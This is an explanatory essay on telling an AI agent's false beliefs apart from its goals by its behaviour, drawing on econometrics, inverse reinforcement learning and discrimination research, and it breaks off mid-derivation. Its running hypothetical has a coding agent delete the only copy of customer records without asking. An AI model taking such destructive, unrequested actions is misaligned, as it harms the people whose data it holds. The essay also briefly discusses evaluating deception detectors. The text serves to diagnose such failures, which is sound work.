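# Telling an AI System's Mistaken Beliefs from Its Goals by Its Behaviour

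## Behaviour, beliefs and goals: the terms of the problem

An agent's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its goals. An observer who sees only the behaviour can therefore often explain it in two ways: the agent pursued an acceptable goal but acted on a false belief, or it had accurate beliefs and pursued an unwanted goal. Economists have studied this kind of ambiguity since the mid-twentieth century because they estimate preferences from people's recorded choices. Machine-learning researchers encountered it when they began to infer goals from demonstrations. Developers of AI systems now face it whenever a system does something nobody asked for.

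Suppose a company tells a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a large directory of old database files, deletes it without asking and reports that the job is done. The files were the only copy of some customer records. Two kinds of agent could have produced the same log of commands. The mistaken agent believed the directory was a redundant backup and would have stopped to ask if it had known better. The reckless agent recognised that the files might well be irreplaceable but gave this little weight compared with finishing the task.

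The two agents need different remedies. Suppose the company adds a line to the agent's instructions listing the directories that have no backup. The mistaken agent now asks before deleting anything in them, but the reckless agent deletes as before because it already knew they had no backup. Mistaking a false belief for recklessness also causes problems. A developer who penalises deletions in training, to correct recklessness the agent never had, may end up with an agent that asks before clearing every temporary file and still cannot tell a backup from an original.

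### From beliefs and goals to behaviour

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that responds with some element of chance. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as the common frame for the two fields named in their title. Its parts are these:

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | In the server example |
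|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s$ | The situation, so far as it bears on what can happen next | A nearly full disk with an old directory on it |
| Action | $a$ | Something the agent can do in that state | Delete, ask, leave alone |
| Policy | $\pi(a\mid s)$ | The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ | How often it deletes in this situation |
| Reward function | $r(s,a)$ | A number for each state and action that stands for what the agent is trying to obtain | The worth of a finished task, the cost of lost records |
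| True dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The actual probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ | The real chance that deletion destroys the only copy |
| Believed dynamics | $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The probability the agent assigns to the same event | The chance as the agent estimates it |
| Discount factor | $\beta$, between 0 and 1 | The weight of a reward one step later relative to one now | How much a loss that surfaces next week counts today |
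| Value function | $V(s)$ | The total discounted reward the agent expects from $s$ onwards | How good or bad it expects things to be afterwards |

In these terms, the mistaken agent has a $\hat p$ that differs from $p$, and the reckless agent has an $r$ that differs from the one its developers wanted. Economists call quantities such as $r$ and $\beta$ structural parameters because they are meant to stay fixed when circumstances change. The policy can change, because it depends on both the agent's goals and its beliefs about the world. The planner is the procedure, errors included, that turns a reward function into a policy.

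Beliefs and goals meet in a single quantity, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the later reward the agent expects, averaged over the outcomes it thinks possible. The agent's behaviour depends on the sum of the two.

### The logit choice rule

An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would do exactly the same thing every time it met the same state. People do not behave like that, and neither do language models. Both fields therefore work with choice probabilities, meaning how often the agent takes each action in each state. Economists estimate them by pooling many people who faced the same situation, while a developer can simply run the same AI system from the same starting point a thousand times. The standard formula for these probabilities is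 the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers know as softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\sigma\big)},\qquad V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. Suppose $\sigma=1$ and the agent chooses between deleting and asking. If the two have equal value, it deletes half the time. If deleting is worth 1 more than asking, it deletes 73% of the time, and if deleting is worth 2 more, it does so 88% of the time. As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the probability that the agent takes the better action approaches 1.

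The two fields derive this formula differently. In the dynamic discrete choice model, which John Rust built in 1987 on Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices, the agent deterministically takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a small extra payoff that the agent sees and the economist does not. If these hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and scale $\sigma$, then the probability that a given action has the largest total is exactly the logit expression, and the average of the largest total is exactly the $V(s)$ above.

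Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, gets there through entropy. In the version known as maximum causal entropy IRL, the agent picks a probability $q_a$ for each action, and its objective adds to the expected reward a bonus of $\sigma$ times the entropy $-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$, which is largest when the choice is most evenly spread. Maximising $\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)-\sigma\sum_a q_a\log q_a$, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, gives the condition

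$$Q(s,a)-\sigma\log q_a-\sigma-\eta=0,$$

where $\eta$ is the same number for every action. So $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$, which is the logit rule again, and putting it back into the objective returns the same $V(s)$.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the $Q$ in the two derivations is the same function. Substituting $V$ into the definition of $Q$ gives an equation with $Q$ on both sides, and because $\beta$ is below 1, that equation has exactly one bounded solution. The same rewards, dynamics and discount factor therefore produce the same policy in both models, and the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. Kang sets the noise scale to 1 and the mean of the hidden payoffs to zero. A different mean would add the same constant to every $Q$, which cancels in the logit rule.

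The match holds only if "noisy-rational IRL" means this version. Another popular variant, Boltzmann-rational IRL, also uses a softmax, but Rawat and Rust point out that it computes $Q$ as if all later choices would be free of noise. The two models' predictions can differ considerably. Suppose action A leads to a state with one option and action B to a state with two, after which the process ends, and all rewards are zero, with $\beta=0.9$ and $\sigma=1$. A Boltzmann-rational agent is indifferent and takes B half the time. In the logit model, the state with two options is worth $\log 2\approx0.69$, so the agent takes B with probability 0.65. A researcher who fitted the wrong model would have to invent a reward to explain the difference.

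### What data can determine

The econometric and IRL accounts of noisy choice are an example of the difficulty. The econometric account attributes the noise to hidden payoffs and the IRL account attributes it to a taste for randomness, but no record of states and actions, however long, could be evidence for one over the other. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution over everything the observer can record. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent explanations.

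For example, an instrument might report only the sum of two unknown numbers, $m+n$, with an error that averages to zero. After many readings, the observer is certain that the sum is 10. The pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) predict the same readings, so the sum is identified but $m$ is not, and more readings of the sum would not narrow down $m$. A quantity's identified set contains all the values compatible with the data and the assumptions. For $m$, this is every number. If neither number can be negative, the set shrinks to the range from 0 to 10, and if the observer learns from another source that $n=4$, it shrinks to the single value 6.

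Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps, from observations to their probability distribution and from that distribution to the parameters of behaviour. A larger sample makes only the first step easier. Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, put the second step in general form, with the definitions of equivalence and identification that are still in use. They credited particular cases to earlier work in economics, psychology and biometrics. Their first example is a straight-line relation between two variables that an investigator can measure only with normally distributed error. Whether the slope can be identified depends on a seemingly technical assumption about the distribution of the underlying variable. The slope can be recovered unless that variable is also normal, in which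 case even an infinite sample does not reveal it.

The logit rule for choices has a simple failure of identification, since doubling every reward and $\sigma$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers in both fields therefore usually set the noise to 1 and measure rewards in units of it, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. This failure is mostly harmless, but a rough count of unknowns suggests a more serious one. With two states and two actions, the observer can learn two choice probabilities, one per state, which depend on four rewards, four believed probabilities and a discount factor.

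Economists have long known that such failures can matter for policy. Sargent (1975), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, argued that theories which disagree about what monetary policy can do for unemployment may fit the same historical record equally well. According to An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, Charles Manski observed in 1993 that an individual's choices can be consistent with many combinations of expectations and preferences. This is the general form of the problem of the mistaken and the reckless agent. As Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell acknowledged a related ambiguity when they introduced IRL in 2000, but it concerned only rewards: many reward functions fit the same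 behaviour.

### The assumption of rational expectations

Most applied work avoids the problem Manski raised by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's believed probabilities equal the true ones, $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)$, for every state and action. The researcher can then estimate $p$ from records of what followed each action, substitute it for the agent's beliefs, and solve for the reward function. Miller (2023), in the lecture slides *Identification*, notes that most empirical work in the area takes the dynamics and the discount factor as known. Even with both known, the data narrow the reward function only to a family of functions unless the researcher fixes the payoff of one action in every state.

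In the server case, the deletion was very likely to destroy the only copy, and an observer who makes the assumption must conclude that the agent knew that. Only the agent's goals can then explain the deletion, so the observer will judge a mistaken agent reckless without examining the case.

The assumption of rational expectations has some merit for people, since one generation can learn the odds by watching the one before. But An and colleagues, citing Manski, note that this fails if the odds change between generations or if the later generation cannot see everything that happened to the earlier one. An AI system trained in one environment and deployed in another plausibly meets both conditions. An and colleagues also cite survey research by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, who found that people's beliefs about how long they will live differ substantially from actuarial tables, and that the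 young save 30% too little as a result. An economist who assumed rational expectations would presumably attribute the low saving to impatience. In simulations, An and colleagues found that when agents' beliefs differ from the truth, assuming rational expectations gives estimates of their preferences that do not converge on the right values as the sample grows.

A method can assume rational expectations without mentioning it. Some IRL algorithms are "model-free", meaning that they learn from recorded transitions without estimating the dynamics. Rawat and Rust stress that such a method still assumes rational expectations implicitly, because it uses the transitions that occurred as a stand-in for the ones the agent expected. This matters because even a mild error about the dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward function, as Skalse and Abate prove. Koopmans and Reiersøl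 warned in 1950 that the choice of a model should rest on prior knowledge of the subject and not on "the desire for identifiability". By that standard, rational expectations is hard to defend when the agent is a new kind of system about whose beliefs there is little prior knowledge.

### Belief, desire and action in language models

Everyday explanations of behaviour also refer to beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that a rational agent has desires and beliefs and takes actions, and that someone who knows two of the three can often infer the third. An economist who assumes rational expectations can infer people's desires from their beliefs and actions. Students of animal behaviour tend to infer beliefs from actions, because they can be fairly confident that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate.

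Someone observing a language model knows its actions but not its beliefs or goals. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that researchers disagree about what drives such models have, if any. They think the obvious candidate, reducing the training loss, is about as useful as saying that an animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. The observer also can't assume that the model has the goals its developers intended, since whether it does is the question.

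Beliefs are no easier to pin down, because they shift with the context far more than a person's or an animal's do. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it held to the new identity so firmly that they judged the prompt to have changed what it believed. After the more theatrical prompts in a test of honesty, one line telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop the role. A belief that a tester has established in one conversation may therefore be absent from the next. Testing models that act as agents helps somewhat, since a command that deletes files can contradict what the model has said about them in a way that further statements cannot. Still, this is better evidence about behaviour, which, unlike beliefs and goals, testers could already observe.

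Here, an agent's "goal" and "belief" are the reward function and the set of probabilities that together best account for its behaviour. Smith and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. These definitions are deliberately thin. They imply nothing about inner experience and do not require a sentence stored in the network, although some philosophers hold that a real belief needs an internal representation of that kind.

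One objection to so thin a reading is that it leaves no fact about which of two equally predictive accounts is correct. Smith and colleagues partly accept this. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may believe that it is on the bed, or in a coat pocket, or nothing so definite, and it is not obvious that there is a deeper truth about which. The coding agent's case is different because the two explanations of its behaviour agree only about what has been recorded so far. If the agent is told that the directory has no backup, a mistaken agent asks, while a reckless one deletes. The explanations are observationally equivalent for someone who has only that day's log, but not for someone who can also record what the agent does once it has been told.

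## Why a single decision does not separate probability from value

When the coding agent deleted the directory, it was not certain what the files were. An agent that is uncertain multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (its worth to the agent) by the probability it gives that outcome. Its choice depends on these products, and different combinations of probability and utility can give the same product, so a small chance of a terrible loss can affect the choice as much as a large chance of a mild one.

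Decision theorists use "state" for one way the unknown facts may turn out. Here there are two states: the directory is a spare copy, or it is the only copy. Let $\hat p(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$, $f(s)$ the outcome of action $f$ in that state, and $u_s$ the agent's utility for outcomes there. Then for any positive numbers $k_s$,

$$\sum_s \hat p(s)\,u_s(f(s))=\sum_s \big[k_s\,\hat p(s)\big]\left[\frac{u_s(f(s))}{k_s}\right].$$

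The factors cancel in every term. If we choose them so that the new probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side is the expected utility of a second agent. This agent has different beliefs and goals but makes all the same choices.

For example, suppose the first agent thinks a spare copy and an only copy equally likely, while the second gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The second agent's probability for a spare copy is 1.6 times the first's, so its utilities in that state are the first's multiplied by 1/1.6 = 0.625. Its probability for an only copy is 0.4 times the first's, so its utilities in that state are the first's multiplied by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

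| | Spare copy | Only copy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Delete | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Archive | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Second agent: probability** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Delete | 2.5 | −15 | −1 |
| Archive | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent considers destroying an only copy 1.5 times as bad as clearing a spare copy is good. The second considers it 6 times as bad but is more confident that the files are spare. Noise in their choices does not help an observer tell them apart, because both agents assign each action exactly the same expected utility, not just the same rank. Under the logit rule with $\sigma=1$, both archive the directory 77% of the time and delete it 6% of the time.

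Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general result that an agent's choices are compatible with any set of probabilities that gives no state zero, provided the utilities are rescaled to match. Adding a different constant to the utilities in each state also leaves the choices unchanged, since every action gains the same amount. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, point out that choices do not identify even a probability of zero, since an agent that ignores what happens in a state may either think the state impossible or not care which outcome it gets there.

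### Two agents with the same cut-off

Suppose an agent can take an action that is worth 1 to it if the action proves harmless and $-L$ if it does harm, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent believes that the probability of harm is $\hat p$, it proceeds when $(1-\hat p)-\hat pL>0$, which means when the odds of harm as it sees them, $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$, are below $1/L$. Now let those believed odds be $k$ times the true odds. In terms of the true probability $p$, the agent proceeds when

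$$\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{1}{kL}.$$

Agent A has correct beliefs ($k=1$) and $L=4$, so it proceeds when the true odds of harm are below 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Agent B has $L=9$ but believes the odds of harm are 4/9 of their true value ($k=4/9$). Its $kL$ is also 4, so it has the same 20% cut-off.

A tester who varies the true risk and records where each agent stops can, with enough trials, locate the cut-off as precisely as needed. This identifies only the product $kL$, so any positive $L$ fits the observed behaviour if $k=4/L$. An observer who assumes rational expectations sets $k=1$ and concludes that both agents have $L=4$, which is wrong about B. If the developers wanted $L=9$, an observer who trusts that training achieved it concludes that both agents underestimate the risk, which is wrong about A.

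The tester can tell the two agents apart by giving them correct information. Suppose the tester tells each agent the true probability of harm before each task, and the agent believes it. A already knew this probability, so its cut-off stays at 20%. B now has $k=1$ and $L=9$, so its cut-off falls to 10%.

| True probability of harm | B's belief before | A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
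| 5% | 2.3% | proceeds | proceeds | proceeds |
| 15% | 7.3% | proceeds | proceeds | stops |
| 25% | 12.9% | stops | stops | stops |

The information changes B's behaviour only when the true risk is between 10% and 20%. A tester who provided it only for very safe and very dangerous tasks would see neither agent respond and might mistake B for A.

The two agents behave identically if each always takes the option it considers better. With logit noise and $\sigma=1$, they differ slightly, and at a true risk of 50%, A proceeds 18% of the time and B 11%. A tester could in principle use this difference to tell them apart, but only by knowing the exact form of both the noise and B's error. The difference disappears if B estimates the probability of harm at half its true value $p$, instead of multiplying the odds by 4/9, because its expected utility from proceeding is then $1-10(p/2)=1-5p$, which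 equals A's at every level of risk.

### Savage's assumption and where it fails

The usual way to rule out rescaling comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives an agent's probabilities from its choices. It assumes state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever state occurs. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than if it is sunny, and money is worth the same to them in both cases, they must think rain is more likely. An investigator can work out how much more likely by varying the prizes. The rescaling in the server example violates the assumption because it shrinks utilities in one state and enlarges them in the other.

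The assumption is very useful where it is sound. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that an analyst can recover an agent's beliefs and check them against the true frequencies by varying the options on offer and recording both the agent's choices and how the uncertain events turned out.

It is least plausible where the agent has a stake in what it is uncertain about. Karni and Schmeidler's examples are insurance for irreplaceable things such as life, health and heirlooms, and crimes that may cost the offender their freedom. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, works through a case adapted from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife privately gives him a 10% chance of recovery. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed,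 and the most she will pay for it is $10,000. At that price she stands to gain $90,000 in one state and lose $10,000 in the other, so

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{paralysed})}{\Pr(\text{recovers})}=\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{\text{value of a dollar if he recovers}}{\text{value of a dollar if he is paralysed}}.$$

A dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. An economist who assumes it is worth the same to her either way will wrongly infer that she gives him a 90% chance of recovery.

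The economist could not detect the mistake from the wife's choices. They satisfy all of Savage's conditions for consistent choice, and a state-independent utility function fits them perfectly, even though it is not her actual utility function. Tsakas argues that the literature has often confused the existence of such a function with its being the right one. In other cases no such function exists, and the economist can at least see that the method has failed. This happens, for instance, when a risk-seeking wife has already bought a second policy that the economist does not know about.

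Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same problem. The quadratic scoring rule, a common scheme, pays a forecaster a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. The wife would do best to report a 90% chance that her husband is well, because she minds the penalty far more if he is. An experimenter who compared her report with a doctor's estimate of 10% would probably attribute the difference to wishful thinking.

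Every rescaled version predicts the same choices among the same bets, so some theorists have replied that the true belief hardly matters. But it matters to anyone who needs to know the belief for another purpose. In Tsakas's example, the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery exceeds 80%, and relies on the wife's opinion. The employer needs to know how likely she thinks his recovery is, and predicting her insurance purchases doesn't require that.

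Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". According to Karni and Schmeidler, Kenneth Arrow went further in 1974 and held that observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs once utility depended on the state. Karni and Schmeidler replied that this depends on what one is willing to assume about behaviour. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) derived probabilities and utilities together. They used the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution as well as its actual preferences, and added an axiom that the two be consistent.

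The example of A and B shows why a stipulated probability helps. If an agent is told to suppose a given risk of harm and does so, the point where it stops reveals $L$. Dividing the product $kL$ by $L$ then gives $k$. The axiom is needed because this method fails if the agent's goals change in the hypothetical case. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) also identifies a technical weakness in the 1983 system, which depends on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so does not guarantee a unique belief, whereas a development of Karni and Schmeidler's earlier axioms does.

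Those earlier axioms require more of the agent. A football fan must be able to rank watching in the stadium in the rain against watching at home in sunshine, though nobody can choose the weather. Karni and Schmeidler concede that such a choice is hard to imagine, but note that people sometimes choose between different probabilities of the same state, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution must use preferences that extend beyond choices.

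### Identifying a belief through a proxy

Tsakas's own solution still uses ordinary bets, but the wife bets on a proxy instead of on her husband's recovery. The proxy is a second uncertain fact that is connected with his recovery but that she has no reason to care about for its own sake.

Suppose the husband enters a clinical trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets a promising drug or a placebo. His wife knows about the toss but not the result. The investigator offers her bets on which treatment he had, some of which count only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Within either group of bets his health is fixed, so the value of a dollar is fixed too, and the usual methods work. Say they show that she would put the probability that he had the drug at 0.80 if he recovers and at 0.40 if he does not. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 0.50, so her probability $\lambda$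 that he recovers must satisfy

$$0.80\lambda+0.40(1-\lambda)=0.50,$$

which gives $\lambda=0.25$. This is her belief now that the drug is a possibility. To find what she believed before the trial, the investigator fills in the joint probabilities:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo does not change her estimate of his chances, so her original belief is the probability of recovery in the placebo row, 0.05/0.50 = 10%. From that belief and her insurance choice, we can calculate the 81-to-1 ratio in the value of a dollar.

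The method has four conditions. The wife must not care which treatment he had once she knows how he is. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. Her probability for the proxy must match an objective one, such as that of the coin toss, and she must think that the treatment and the outcome are related. The investigator can test only the last condition with ordinary choices, and only if the first is true. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in econometrics, because the investigator still makes an untestable assumption but can look for a setting where it is easy to believe. If the drug had side effects that the wife minded, the investigator could use a harmless gene linked to recovery as the proxy instead.

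In principle a tester could do the same with A and B. Suppose the true risk of harm is 20%, so that A believes 20% and B believes 10%, and a coin toss decides whether the tester installs a safeguard that both agents think halves the risk. The agents then bet on how the coin landed. If harm occurred, both would put the probability that the safeguard was absent at 67%. If no harm occurred, A would put it at 47.1% and B at 48.6%. The tester could work out the two beliefs from these figures, but an error of 1.5 percentage points in the no-harm figure would make A look like B. Even if the safeguard removed the risk entirely, the gap would widen only to about 3 points, because harm is rare and its absence is therefore weak evidence about the coin. The tester would also need bets that matter to an AI system, and would have to trust that the system believed the coin was fair.

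### Distaste and false belief in studies of discrimination

Economists have met the same problem in research on hiring, where they usually trace discrimination to one of two sources. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes dealing with a group. In statistical discrimination, the employer cares only about productivity but uses a group's average to estimate an individual's. Economists have generally assumed that the employer is right about the average. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) consider employers who are wrong about it.

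In their model, an employer sees a test score, combines it with a belief about the group's average productivity, and hires the applicant if the resulting estimate reaches some standard. A taste against a group appears as a higher standard for its members. In one of their numerical cases, the score has a weight of 0.8 and the believed average a weight of 0.2. The employer believes that group M averages 5 and hires its members at an estimated productivity of 6, so an applicant from M needs a score of 6.25. Three quite different employers would all require 6.75 from an applicant in group F:

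| Employer | Standard for F | Believed average of F | Score required of F | Average required over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, no distaste | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.75 | 6.19 |
| Distaste, same belief about both groups | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.75 | 6.49 |
| Distaste and a lower believed average | 6.3 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 6.41 |

Bohren and colleagues call the set of all such combinations an isodiscrimination curve. Hiring records, however extensive, can show which curve an employer is on but not where on it the employer is. Researchers often try to settle this with an outcomes-based test, which compares decisions with the groups' actual productivity. If the true average of F is 4.5, a researcher who assumes accurate beliefs will assign all three employers to the last row, and so will conclude that the first employer, who has no distaste for anyone, is prejudiced. Without that assumption, the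 test can at most rule out, in some cases, that an employer is both accurate and impartial. Ashesh Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes can show more because it restricts what may affect preferences.

Few researchers looked for this mistake, so it was easy to make. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tested whether the source was taste or belief, but only 11 discussed the possibility that the beliefs were inaccurate, and 7 (6.7% of the 105) tested for it. The share that tested for it was only slightly higher from 2014 to 2018, at 3 of 31 papers.

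They also ran an experiment in which the two readings led to different conclusions. They recruited 589 people online to answer 50 maths questions and another 577 to act as employers, who saw profiles of these workers and named the highest wage they would pay. A hired worker earned the employer one cent per correct answer, which puts wages and performance on the same scale. On average, employers offered Americans 2.14 cents less than Indians. The Americans had answered 0.65 more questions correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the outcomes-based test would indicate prejudice against Americans. But the employers believed that Americans had answered 2.72 fewer correctly. Employers with that belief and no preference would have offered Americans 2.72 cents less, so the smaller actual gap indicates a slight preference against Indians.

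A residual may reflect a preference other than prejudice, as the results for men and women show. Men answered 3.32 more questions correctly than women, but employers offered them only 1.05 cents more, so the standard test implies a taste against men. When Bohren and colleagues used the employers' own estimate of the gap, 1.89 questions, most of that apparent taste disappeared. They add that the rest may reflect a preference for paying people equally.

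They propose three remedies. The most direct is to ask employers what they believe and add the stated probabilities or averages to the record of their choices. This identifies the employers' preferences, but outcome data is still needed to tell whether their beliefs are accurate.

Another remedy is to vary how much employers know about each applicant. As an employer sees more test scores, the believed group average counts for less, but any distaste for the group stays the same. The last column of the table applies their formula to an average over four tests, for which an applicant from M would need 6.06. The extra score the first employer requires of applicants from F falls from 0.5 to about 0.13, while the extra score the second requires falls only to about 0.43. The additional information has to be of the same kind, because if a researcher adds a school record to a test score, employers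 may think the record is more informative for one group than for the other, and the ambiguity returns.

The third remedy is to give employers the correct averages and see whether they change their offers, as in the example of A and B. When Bohren and colleagues did this, the premium for Indian workers fell by 1.07 cents, or half. The gap between men and women, which employers had underestimated, widened by 0.64 cents. Correct information makes behaviour more accurate, but not necessarily more equal. The researchers did not ask about beliefs again, so it is unclear whether the remaining premium for Indian workers came from taste or from employers who did not fully believe the figures.

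That uncertainty limits the test more generally, because people may keep a false belief for reasons connected with their preferences. In another online labour market, *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (2022) found that employers' response to information about the productivity of Black and White workers depended on their implicit biases. If B similarly discounted what the tester told it, its cut-off would stay near 20%, and the tester would conclude that B had A's goals.

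## Why sequences of actions do not separate a wrong world model from a different reward

The choices considered so far came one at a time. An agent at work acts, sees what happens and acts again in a situation it has partly brought about. Observing this whole sequence still does not separate the agent's beliefs about the world from its goals, even though an agent that plans ahead relies on those beliefs at every step. For any agent that follows the logit model, and any other set of beliefs, there is a reward function that makes an agent with those other beliefs behave identically in every state, so watching for longer cannot tell the two agents apart.

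### Exchanging a belief for a reward

Let the original agent have reward $r$, believed dynamics $\hat p$, value function $V$ and action values $Q$. Choose any other believed dynamics $\tilde p$, and give a new agent those beliefs together with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}\big[\hat p(s'\mid s,a)-\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s').$$

The extra term is the later reward that the original agent expects from the action, minus what it would expect if it held the other beliefs. To find the new agent's action values, try the original $V$ as its value function:

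$$\tilde r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')=Q(s,a).$$

The terms in $\tilde p$ cancel and leave the original $Q$. The value function $V$ came from the original agent, but it is also consistent with the new agent's action values, because under the logit rule $V$ depends only on $Q$, which has not changed. The equation for the action values has only one bounded solution because $\beta$ is below 1, so the new agent's action values must be $Q$. The two agents therefore have the same choice probabilities in every state.

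Every sequence of states and actions also has the same probability under both explanations. That probability is the product of the agent's choice probabilities and the true transition probabilities. The choice probabilities are the same for both agents, and the true transition probabilities depend on the world, not on either agent's beliefs.

For example, suppose an agent can proceed with a task at once or ask first. Success is worth 10 to it, failure 0 and asking 7. Let $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=1$, which is harmless here because the task ends after one step. An eager agent correctly believes the chance of success is 0.5, but it also likes proceeding, which is worth 3 to it whatever the outcome. An optimistic agent has no such liking but believes the chance is 0.8. The formula gives the optimistic agent's reward for proceeding as $3+(0.5-0.8)\times10=0$.

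| | Eager agent | Optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for proceeding | 3 | 0 |
| Believed chance of success | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of proceeding | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Proceeds | 73% of the time | 73% of the time |
| Value of proceeding once told that the chance is 0.5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Proceeds once told | 73% of the time | 12% of the time |

If the task repeats, a mistaken belief and a liking for proceeding can still produce the same behaviour, but the size of the liking that matches a given error changes. Suppose the agent faces the task every day with a discount factor of $\beta=0.9$, and starting a day with a working system is worth 10 more to it than starting with a broken one. Adding 0.3 to its believed probability of success then has the same effect on its choices as a liking for proceeding worth $0.9\times0.3\times10=2.7$. An observer who watched for a year could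 learn how often the agent proceeds, but not whether the belief or the liking was the reason.

The ambiguity remains even if an optimistic agent learns from its failures. If it lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, proceeding is now worth 6 to it, so it proceeds only 27% of the time. The same record fits an agent whose estimate was 0.5 all along and whose liking for proceeding fell from 3 to 1 as the failures mounted. The proof covers such cases if the state includes the agent's history, but the substitute reward then depends on that history and may look contrived. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), An and colleagues avoid the problem in finite-horizon models by assuming that payoffs and transition probabilities stay the same over time.

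Without some such restriction, even the claim that the agent is pursuing a goal cannot be tested. Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that an analyst who knows nothing about an agent's payoffs or beliefs can explain any sequence of actions as those of an agent maximising its utility over time.

### What a complete record leaves open

Economists reached the general result well before IRL researchers did. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes* (Rust, 1994) showed that the dynamic discrete choice model is in general not identified. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) cites that chapter for the case where both beliefs and preferences may vary.

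Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly what an economist must assume to recover an agent's payoffs from its choices. They assume rational expectations, which they call "perfect expectations", but the economist must still fix the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden payoffs, and the agent's current and future preferences for one reference action. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the choice probabilities, but different assumptions give a different set that fits just as well. Knowing when the process ends does not help, because the economist needs an assumption about the reference action in every period, not just the last.

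In an extreme case, which Magnac and Thesmar credit to Manski, any agent that looks ahead is observationally equivalent to one with $\beta=0$, which cares only about the present. In the example, this agent would have a liking of 8 for proceeding and 7 for asking, and no interest in whether the task succeeds. It too would proceed 73% of the time, but correcting its beliefs about success would not change its behaviour.

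Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the same gap from the side of IRL. They take the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise as known. Under the logit rule, $\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and substituting the definition of $Q$ gives

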